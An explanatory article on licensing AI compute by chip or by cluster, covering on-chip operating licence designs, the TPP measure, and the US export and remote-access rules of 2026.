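# Licensing AI compute by the chip or by the cluster: technical scope, politics and who would hold the licences

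## What a compute licence can attach to

Under compute licensing, anyone who wants to export, own, operate or rent out the hardware that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) must first get a government's permission. The main component of that hardware is the accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The United States already requires licences to export the strongest accelerators to China and a number of other countries. Researchers and legislators have proposed broader schemes, which differ in whether the licence attaches to a single chip, a group of chips working together, the building that houses them, or the computing power that a customer rents.

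Hardware is a target for licensing because data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are hard to control. Anyone can copy them and send them across a border, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep from others. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that very few companies make the best chips: Nvidia dominates design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates fabrication, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML and a few others. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule aimed at these chips could therefore, in principle, leave nearly all other electronics alone.

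### Two meanings of "licence"

The word "licence" has two meanings in this debate. A legal licence is a government's permission, which an exporter applies for and officials grant or refuse. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, handles these applications. If a buyer later passes the chips to someone who should not have them, the chips still work, and the government's remedy is to find and penalise the people responsible.

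An operating licence is a signed digital file without which a chip will not run, or will run only slowly. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a security module that makes the chip depend on a key, much like the key that unlocks paid software, which the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. O'Gara and colleagues call the same idea "offline licensing". A breach has an immediate and automatic consequence, because the chip stops or slows once the file lapses, wherever the chip is.

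Export licences and operating licences can exist without each other. US export licences do not depend on operating licences, and CNAS points out that some companies already sell hardware under operating licences for ordinary commercial reasons. The think tank would like to link the two. It suggests that firmware updates (changes to the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) could give exported chips an early form of operating licence tied to the terms of the export licence. A person who says that every AI chip should need a licence may therefore mean a government permit or a technical control on the chip itself, and someone could reasonably support the permit but oppose the control.

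### Trigger, enforcement and holder

Any licensing scheme has to specify what triggers the need for a licence, where enforcement takes place, and who must hold the licence. People often treat these as one question, but each can be answered independently of the others.

Licensing can depend on the properties of the individual chip, as it does under a US rule from January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to send advanced accelerators to China. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that fall below two ceilings, one on processing power and one on memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 falls below both. The exporter needs the licence and must certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have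 received.

Enforcement under this rule happens mostly before the chips leave the country. An independent American laboratory must confirm their specifications, and may do so by testing a sample from each batch. The company that receives the chips must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the exporter must list any remote users based in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. All of these checks rely on paperwork and testing rather than on the chip itself.

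A government could also attach the duty to a training run, a data centre or a cluster, meaning any set of accelerators networked to share one workload. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers to report any AI system that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, but did not require a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the US rule of November 2026 on remote access has a trigger based on how much computing power a data centre provides to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

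A government can enforce a compute licence at the point of sale through sellers and customs officers, at the site through inspectors, or in the chip itself. O'Gara and colleagues treat enforcement in hardware as several separate mechanisms, because a chip that refuses to run without a file, a chip that limits how many others it can connect to, and a chip that only reports its location are different devices. A country could adopt one of these without the others.

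It can be hard to identify who should hold the licence, because several companies may be involved in one machine. One company can own the accelerators, another can operate the data centre, and a third can rent time on the chips from abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this last arrangement as remote access, in which the customer uses the computing power but never takes possession of the hardware. The duty to hold a licence can also move during a chip's life. Under the November rule, the exporter may need the licence at first, but a later change of use can shift the duty to the data centre's owner or operator, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

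The choice of trigger therefore doesn't settle whom a licensing scheme affects. Suppose a government required licences only for very large clusters, but enforced the requirement through a lock in every accelerator. Few companies would need a licence, but everyone who bought an accelerator would get one with a lock. Much of the disagreement about the burden of compute licensing comes from this difference between who needs permission and whose hardware has to change.

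### From one chip to linked data centres

The possible licensing units follow the levels at which companies build AI hardware. The smallest is the single accelerator. Nvidia's current generation is the Rubin graphics processing unit (GPU), which has 288 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory beside the processor, according to the company's specifications.

Even a law that licensed individual chips would need to define "chip". The same specifications count 12 separate chips, including memory, inside one Rubin GPU. Nvidia has also used two names for the same Rubin rack. Notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood list it as NVL144, which reflects the two processor dies in each GPU, but record that Nvidia called it NVL72 in January 2026. A rule that charged or counted "per chip" without defining the term could be out by a factor of two.

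The next unit up is the server, a single machine that usually holds eight accelerators. Nvidia's current version is the HGX Rubin NVL8. The unit above that is the rack, a cabinet about as tall as a person. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs with 20.7 terabytes (TB), or 20,700 GB, of fast memory in total.

Racks then combine into pods. TrendForce's *Beyond the Chip* defines a pod as a standalone AI computing unit with its own processors, network, storage and software. It also describes the "scale-up" links that let many chips, sometimes in several racks, operate as one system. Nvidia's standard block has eight racks, or 576 GPUs. Google builds much larger pods. Its training chip, the TPU 8t, comes in "superpods" of 9,600 chips, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. The TPU 8i, which runs finished models, comes in pods of 1,152 chips. Google's *Our eighth generation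 TPUs* describes each of these pods as 36 groups of eight boards, with four chips on each board.

The next units above the pod are the data centre and the set of data centres that share work. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's new network can join up to 134,000 TPU 8t chips within one data centre, and more than a million across several sites. The table gives the whole range. Where makers publish only the memory of one chip, the total is that figure multiplied by the number of chips.

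| Level | Example from 2026 | Accelerators | Fast memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia Rubin GPU | 1 | 288 GB |
| Server | Nvidia HGX Rubin NVL8 | 8 | about 2.3 TB |
| Rack | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 20.7 TB |
| Pod | Nvidia SuperPOD | 576 | about 166 TB |
| Pod | Google TPU 8i pod | 1,152 | about 330 TB |
| Pod | Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | about 2,000 TB |
| Data centre | 100-megawatt site with Rubin GPUs | about 40,000 | about 12,000 TB |
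| Data centre | Google TPU 8t network in one data centre | up to 134,000 | about 29,000 TB |
| Linked data centres | Google TPU 8t network across sites | over 1 million | over 216,000 TB |

The TPU rows use 216 GB of memory per chip for the TPU 8t and 288 GB for the TPU 8i, as listed in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. The figures for the 100-megawatt site are NVIDIA's own.

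The boundaries between these levels are partly physical and partly a matter of branding. A Rubin GPU exchanges data with its own memory at 19.2 TB a second, with the other GPUs in its rack at 3 TB a second, and with the network outside at 0.45 TB a second. Each step outwards is roughly six or seven times slower, so the edge of the rack is a real performance boundary. "Pod" is defined much less precisely. An Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs works as one machine and would count as a pod by some definitions, while Google uses the word for something more than a hundred times larger. A law that used "a pod" as its licensing threshold would therefore treat the two companies very differently.

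### Why model size decides the number of chips

An AI model is, physically, a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. To run the model at a useful speed, an operator has to hold the whole list in the accelerators' fast memory. The amount of memory follows from a simple multiplication:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A small model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, needs 16 GB of memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so the model fits easily on one chip.

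Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, the weights take up about 1,050 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so an operator needs at least 14 of them to hold the weights alone. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice that means two servers. The operator also needs some additional memory for the text that the model is processing.

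Besides the size of the model, these numbers depend heavily on precision and hardware generation. The same model needs 27 H100s at 16 bits, but only 7 if the operator compresses the weights to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. The 8-bit version fills 14 H100s but fits on four Rubin GPUs. A legal threshold based on the number of chips will therefore let through larger models every time memory per chip grows or compression improves, unless someone keeps revising it.

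Training a model takes several times more memory than using it. During use the chips need only the weights. During training they also have to store, for every parameter, a gradient, which is the direction in which the latest batch of examples suggests that the parameter should move. The optimiser, the procedure that makes the adjustments, keeps records of its own. In one common recipe the storage for each parameter consists of:

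- 2 bytes for the weight and 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that very small adjustments do not vanish in rounding;
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients.

Training therefore takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, eight times what the model needs in use at 16 bits. The model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB, which is more than one H100 can hold. A model of Mistral Large 4's size would need about 16,800 GB, or 210 H100s. The chips must also temporarily store intermediate results from training, which adds to the total. Developers can reduce the memory needed for training, but it remains much more than the model needs in use.

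Memory sets only the minimum number of chips. The full training state of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters would fit in the memory of 59 Rubin GPUs, which is less than one rack, but training the model from scratch on a single rack would take far too long. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training the small model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. An H100 that sustains 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would need about 57 years to finish, while a thousand of them would need about three weeks.

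Developers train the most advanced models on very large numbers of chips; O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example. These chips must constantly exchange results, so fast connections matter as much as the number of chips. To run a finished model, an operator needs a group of chips large enough to hold the weights, and can serve more customers by adding groups that hardly communicate with each other. A licence that attaches to large, tightly connected clusters therefore mainly affects training, while one that attaches to each chip affects both training and use.

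### How US rules measure a chip

A licensing rule also needs some measure of power, and US export controls use total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. Manufacturers conventionally count this as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the data sheet. For the H100, that speed is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,800.

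TPP includes the bit length because most accelerators work faster on less precise numbers. The H100 performs about half as many operations a second at 16 bits as at 8, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same TPP for both. When a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest figure counts. The rule ignores the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

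Both provisions matter for newer hardware. NVIDIA's figures for a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs imply about 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second per GPU, which gives a TPP of about 140,000 under the rule. The 16-bit figure would give only 64,000, and the advertised sparse 4-bit figure would give 200,000. At a TPP of 140,000, one Rubin GPU amounts to nearly nine H100-equivalents.

The 2023 rule put a chip in its most restricted category if its TPP was 4,800 or more, about a third of the H100's. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 could also fall into that category if it packed that power into a small enough area of silicon. This was meant to stop buyers from gathering large numbers of small, dense chips instead. Chips below 4,800 were not controlled if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, which exempted many gaming cards. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case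 review up to a TPP just under 21,000, a limit that includes the H200 but is far too low for Rubin.

Because TPP is a plain number, regulators can add it up across many chips. The remote-access rule sets a combined threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. Only about 86 Rubin GPUs, slightly more than one rack, would reach the same threshold.

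TPP's obvious weakness is that it leaves out memory and connection speed. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has considerably more memory and can hold a larger model. The Bureau's separate ceiling on memory bandwidth, from January 2026, partly fills this gap. The omission is more serious for clusters, because 758 H100s in one tightly connected system can do things that the same number in unconnected servers cannot.

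Some people want a licence for every high-end chip, backed by an operating licence built into the hardware, while others would require a licence only for clusters and data centres above a certain size. Another proposal would have the chips limit how many of them can work together. Opponents reject any mandatory scheme.

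## The case for licensing every chip

Supporters of licensing every chip want governments to keep control of accelerators after the sale, through operating licences that expire every few days or weeks. CNAS calls today's export controls "lackluster as a stand-alone solution". Controls broad enough to work reduce American chip firms' sales and risk alienating partner countries, and smugglers still get chips through.

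### What supporters expect from it

Operating licences would make stolen and smuggled chips much less useful. A smuggler can hide a chip from customs officers, but someone would still have to renew its licence. Petrie (2024) explains in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* that a stolen chip would not work for long, and that anyone running smuggled chips would have to file false applications. If an inspection showed that chips were missing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them, wherever they were. Buyers would presumably pay less for a chip that might stop working within weeks, so smuggling would be less profitable.

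A government could also withdraw its permission after a sale, because the regulator could simply stop renewing the licences. Petrie adds that the regulator could withhold licences more widely if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list operating licences among the tools for a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide halt to training runs above a set size. They concede that some of these tools are not ready, particularly those that need hardware changes.

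*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a practical reason to use an expiring licence rather than a remote off switch: no one can reliably send a signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. With an expiring licence, the chip stops if no renewal arrives. The same point favours licensing chips over licensing buildings, because a lock inside a chip goes with it even to a data centre that inspectors don't know about and so can't check.

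Supporters also consider the lock less intrusive than monitoring. The licence file in Petrie's 2024 design contains no information about what the chip is calculating, so a regulator could enforce the licence without entering the building or seeing a company's models and data. CNAS argues that on-chip controls do not need secret monitoring or insecure "back doors", although opponents of a mandate disagree.

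Chip makers could also benefit if governments let them sell locked chips to customers who cannot buy unlocked ones. In January 2024, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise companies access to certain export markets in return for specific security features. In a follow-up that December, CNAS (2024) suggested exempting chips with such features from new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, would similarly leave existing controls in place and extend them only for less secure chips.

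Another argument for building licensing features into chips early is that governments could then act quickly in a crisis. CNAS notes that they would not have to activate the features straight away. A government that had waited to build them would need years to get new hardware into use.

### Where the idea came from

In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for technical ideas that could support its export controls. Two reports in January 2024 then set out operating licences for AI chips. The CNAS report, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date, so owners would have to install security fixes, including fixes to the module itself. It would also check for an operating licence "where applicable", so every such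 chip would have the module but would not necessarily need a licence.

The other report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, came from Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They were looking for technical features that would justify exempting some chips from export controls. Kulp later worked with O'Gara and colleagues, who summarise the RAND scheme as a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence grants a certain amount of computing, the meter tracks how much the chip has done, and the throttle slows or stops the chip once the licence runs out.

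The choice of meter partly determines which uses a regulator can restrict. The meter could count hours, energy, calculations or data moving to and from memory. A meter that counted data passing between chips would mainly restrict work spread over many accelerators, such as large training runs, while a simple timer would restrict every use equally. The throttle can also target particular functions, for example by slowing only memory transfers.

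Parts of the scheme already have commercial equivalents. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. Petrie cites the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021. He thinks an operating licence would probably be simpler to build than those limits, since the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. Both examples show that a company can sell hardware with some functions locked, but neither was a test against a well-funded attacker.

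### How the firmware version would work

In a 2024 paper, Petrie turned the general idea into a specific design. He chose the simplest version he could so that manufacturers might deliver it as a firmware update, even to chips already in use.

When the chip powers on, a procedure called secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware. The chip will not start if the signature is missing or wrong. A second safeguard, rollback protection, stores the lowest firmware version that the chip may run. This number can only go up, so the owner cannot return to an older version that had no licensing rule.

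The chip then looks in its memory for a licence, which is a small file with four parts:

- the identity number of the chip that the licence is for;
- the number of the licence itself;
- an allowance, measured in clock cycles, which are the ticks of the chip's internal clock;
- the regulator's digital signature.

The chip checks each part of the licence. The identity number must match the chip, and the licence number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before. The allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance). The signature must come from the regulator, which creates it with a private key that nobody else holds. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which can only be used to confirm signatures. Since the manufacturer signs the firmware, an owner cannot simply substitute a different public key. The lock therefore depends on both the regulator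 and the manufacturer keeping their private keys secret.

If the licence passes, the chip records the licence's number, so that the owner cannot use it twice, and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error message and does no more calculations until the owner supplies one.

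To renew a licence, the owner sends the regulator the chips' identity numbers, possibly with details of their location and purpose. If the regulator approves the request, it signs new licences, which the manufacturer's existing servers could deliver. The chip never has to be online. For machines with no internet connection, Petrie suggests that the owner could apply by email or through a web portal and then load the licence files by hand.

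He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they correspond closely to time in use, which is easy to write into a regulation. Chips probably also have several clocks, so comparing them could reveal tampering. But cycles measure time rather than computing power. By the TPP measure, a week's licence for a Rubin GPU would allow nearly nine times as much computing as one for an H100. This difference matters little if the aim is only to switch chips on or off, but it makes the cycle count a poor basis for limiting how much computing a company does.

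### How many licences a company would need

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. If a chip runs at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, the licence lasts for:

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Each chip would need about 54 licences a year, and a company with 10,000 chips would need about 536,000.

That figure overstates the paperwork. Officials would decide whether to approve each company, not each file, and software could then sign, send and load the licences. A chip could also store several licences, so it would not have to stop every week and wait for the next. Petrie expects owners to face only occasional reporting, most of which they could automate, and notes that most AI chips belong to large companies that can manage this.

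Larger allowances would reduce the number further. A licence for 10<sup>16</sup> cycles would last 68 days, and the same company would need about 54,000 a year. But a smuggled chip can keep working for the length of its licence after the regulator cuts it off. A store of ten one-week licences works like one ten-week licence. Petrie suggests that regulators could ask for signed proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more. This would limit hoarding, but any such scheme still trades convenience for the owner against speed of enforcement.

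The chip's memory also limits how many licences it can use. To prevent reuse, the chip must record each licence somewhere the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie proposes using spare space in tiny fuses, each of which the chip can change only once, and guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be free. If each licence used one bit, five years of 6.8-day licences would take about 268 bits. A chip with only 100 spare bits would need licences of at least 18 days to last as long. Restarts would use up the bits faster, because in the basic design a chip loses the rest of its allowance whenever it powers off and needs a new licence when it restarts.

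Petrie also describes a version for chips without suitable memory. Each time it starts, the chip would generate a request containing random data, and the regulator would sign an approval valid only for that request. The chip would not need to record past licences, but the system would be more complicated and the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

### Whether the lock would hold

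Most chip security protects the owner of a computer from outsiders. An operating licence has to withstand the owner, who has the chip and can spend months studying it. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features are not usually built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. O'Gara and colleagues add that features that work well today would become much more attractive targets if governments relied on them to control AI.

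Licensing could fail because the firmware contains mistakes, or because an attacker tampers with the records of past licences, the meter or the mechanism that halts the chip. Someone could also steal the regulator's private key and issue licences that every chip accepts as genuine. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that one stolen key would not be enough.

Petrie is most concerned with how easily an attack would scale to many chips. Developers train advanced models on thousands of chips, so an attack that needs expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip is of limited use to them. A firmware flaw is more serious, because one discovery could unlock every chip running the same version. Manufacturers can fix flaws and raise the minimum permitted version, but this does not protect a chip whose owner never installs the update. Petrie therefore wants independent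 researchers to test the firmware before release, and rewards for people who report flaws privately.

How much security a chip needs depends on who might attack it. CNAS distinguishes between attackers who will spend little and are anxious not to be caught, those who will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who do not care who knows. It proposes firmware locks as an additional precaution for exports to places where smuggling is likely. The next stage would be "tamper-evident" chips, on which any interference leaves a permanent trace. Inspectors would still have to visit occasionally to check for that trace. The claim that no inspector need enter the building is only fully convincing for "tamper-proof" chips, which CNAS treats as a goal for later generations.

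Tamper-proofing an AI chip is hard for physical and operational reasons that have little to do with cryptography. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts and needs intensive cooling. A sealed enclosure has to let heat out without giving attackers a way in. It also makes repairs difficult, and false alarms could interrupt training. If each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would average nearly three a day.

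Outsiders cannot easily judge how secure current chips are. Petrie bases his belief that the H100 could support his design on a short product document in which NVIDIA describes secure boot and rollback protection. He infers that the chip must have some secure memory, but does not know how much is free. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines a related NVIDIA feature that protects sensitive AI work in the cloud, and reports proprietary components and undocumented functions.

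*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more pessimistic than Petrie, arguing that operating licences do not exist on current hardware and that manufacturers can add them only to chips that already have certain firmware. The two positions are compatible because Petrie claims only that the H100 appears to have the necessary features. NVIDIA could settle whether its own chips have them by publishing more detail or building a trial version of the licensing.

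### Thousands of small locks

Petrie's 2025 proposal is meant to withstand the physical attacks that the firmware design cannot. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread throughout the chip. Each block would control a minor but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would perform it only while the block had a valid allowance. Disabling one block would achieve almost nothing, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the operations they control.

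Every block would renew its permission separately. It would generate a long random number, which the chip would pass to the licensing authority, probably through the owner. The authority would sign a licence valid only for that number and send it back. The block would check the signature and add to its allowance, which would fall with each operation and reset to zero whenever the chip lost power.

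An old licence is useless because each random number is new. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an earlier one would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The block would also hold no secret for an attacker to extract, because it needs only the public key, which the manufacturer would build permanently into the circuit.

The circuitry that checks signatures takes up most of a block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie puts the whole block at under 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the cost is at most:

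10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip

The blocks would use very little silicon, but they would need far more licences than the firmware design. Petrie's figure of 36 trillion licences corresponds to a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would need 200 million licences a day, or 73 billion a year, compared with 536,000 a year for the firmware version. Servers could sign the licences automatically, but the chips would depend on regular contact with those servers.

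Owners could not store licences in advance either, because each one must be issued in response to a number that the block has just produced. However, this also means that after a power cut, every chip in the data centre would need fresh licences before it could restart. To cope with network failures, Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

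The renewals could also trouble operators who keep their data centres offline for security. Petrie suggests random numbers that are 16 bytes long, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes at each renewal. He estimates about 10 kilobytes, which fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks. Both amounts are small, but he accepts that operators may worry about data leaking through this channel.

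Petrie also warns that the blocks might complicate the chip's layout and that a faulty block could stop a legitimate customer's work. He says outside parties would have to audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips to check that nobody had added a hidden weakness. He recommends mixing several types of block, including one that uses no cryptography, so that a single breakthrough could not defeat them all.

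In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) also warns that the blocks sit exposed across the chip with no protective boundary around them. Ansari compares them with the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Petrie and three co-authors, which puts the controls in one additional processor inside a secure enclosure. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits, but it is a single point of failure. The extra processor would handle everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet published how much this would slow the chip.

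### What exists and what is still on paper

Petrie's two papers describe designs but report no working lock or experiment. Ansari surveyed the research from 2022 to 2026 and rated 20 kinds of hardware control by how ready they were for use. Ansari rated on-chip metering, which any operating licence depends on, as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari also lists enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

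Several components are already on the market, including secure boot, rollback protection and the H100's counters, which track calculations and memory use. Ansari warns that a regulator could not simply rely on those counters, because NVIDIA designed them to find faults and they are accessible through the firmware. They might be good enough for a cooperative cloud company under domestic rules, but they are a weak defence against someone trying to cheat.

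Researchers have made some progress on other parts of the problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites two systems, TALOS and Keyfort, that have demonstrated "state continuity" and protection against cloning. State continuity means that nobody can return a device to an earlier state, such as before it used up a licence. Petrie's design needs both properties because a licence must work on only one chip and only once.

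*WADJET* (2026) may be the year's nearest thing to a prototype. It describes a system for authorising whole computing jobs and includes experiments. The system runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. O'Gara and colleagues had suggested FPGAs as a starting point for testing tamper protection where AI chip designers would not cooperate. But permission to run a job is different from a licence that keeps a whole chip working, and success on an FPGA would not show that the same method works on a data-centre GPU.

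### How long it would take

Firmware is much quicker to change than hardware, and the published estimates reflect this.

| Stage | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware proof of concept | 3 months | Petrie |
| More robust firmware | 6 months | Petrie |
| Firmware lock on new chips and some existing ones | up to 12 months, in the best case | Petrie |
| Hardware with adequate protection against tampering | 18 months to 4 years | CNAS |
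| Hardware lock in new chips | 2 to 4 years | Petrie |
| Widespread use of the new hardware | a further 4 years | Ansari |

The hardware timetable rests on a single estimate from the CNAS report of January 2024, which Petrie cites for his hardware range and Ansari cites for the figure on widespread use. That estimate assumed serious effort from the leading chip companies. Petrie calls his firmware figures rough because the necessary details of chip design are not public.

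If companies began work in December 2026, firmware locks could be in use by the end of 2027 on Petrie's most optimistic schedule. Adequately protected hardware would follow between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and would reach widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Because of this delay, Petrie proposes starting with firmware locks and replacing them later. Both versions could use the same licence files and approval process, so regulators could gain experience with the weaker firmware locks while engineers developed the hardware.

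Delay is a problem for supporters of chip licensing because manufacturers are producing unlocked chips in growing numbers. Ansari adds that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies dominate chip manufacturing, and expects that period to last about as long as the controls take to develop. O'Gara and colleagues see chip design already spreading to more companies, with Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all working on their own chips. Each new design would need its own version of the lock.

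## The case for licensing clusters and data centres

Governments could license clusters or data centres without waiting for new chips. The rules would apply to companies that supply, run or rent out large amounts of computing power, and officials would enforce them through applications, records and inspections. The United States adopted a broadly similar rule in November 2026 that took effect the day it was published, whereas adequately protected hardware locks would take far longer to introduce.

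### Why size matters

The case rests mainly on how much computing it takes to train frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for a long training run. At this rate, one server with eight H100s would need about a thousand years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, all exchanging results over fast links. A government could therefore license only very large clusters and still expect to cover most frontier training.

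Clusters of that size are hard to hide. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 29,000 H100s would need some 37 megawatts before any cooling. The owner has to arrange a grid connection, find or put up a building, and order thousands of servers, and each step leaves records with other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used electricity as a rough guide. Its May 2025 guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That is enough power for nearly 8,000 H100s.

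Licensing clusters would leave small users largely unaffected. A university with two servers would need no licence, and its chips would contain no lock that could fail or expire. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, would have extended US export licensing to the whole world. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), a trade body for American chip companies, complained that the rule covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size", including consumer products and older chips. A threshold based on cluster size would answer this complaint, although the association was not asking for cluster licensing.

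A legal duty can also cover chips that companies bought years ago, which firmware locks might not. A regulator can require the owner of an existing data centre to get a licence.

The disadvantage is that nothing stops automatically if a company lies about its customers or its cluster, and a developer might stay below the threshold by spreading its training over several smaller sites. Cluster licensing therefore depends much more on honest records than an operating licence would.

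### How the remote-access rule works

Since 2023, companies based in China have needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips, even through subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But the same companies could apparently rent time lawfully on the chips in someone else's data centre. National Law Review links this to a surge in chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

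BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect first, with BIS taking comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. It mainly adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exports with both civilian and military uses.

Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The nationality of the ultimate parent company counts, so the rule treats a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm as Chinese.

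The threshold applies to the computing power these customers receive, not to the size of the site. A data centre in France with 100,000 H100s needs no licence under section 744.24 if all its customers are European, but it needs one if it rents 1,000 of those chips to a Chinese company. The rule therefore licenses certain customers' access, with a threshold the size of a modest cluster.

BIS also adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. A provider that offered a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand as one service would exceed the threshold, although neither site would do so alone. Cloud companies routinely connect their sites to share work and keep copies of data, so a large provider's entire network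 might meet this definition. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing that serves customers from restricted countries separate.

It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. WilmerHale describes a total for all companies the rule covers, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the computing power provided to "a" company from a restricted country. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 80 H100s from one provider, the provider would need a licence if the threshold applied to their combined total, but not if it applied to each start-up. Most of the other law firms' summaries use the plural, which fits a combined total better.

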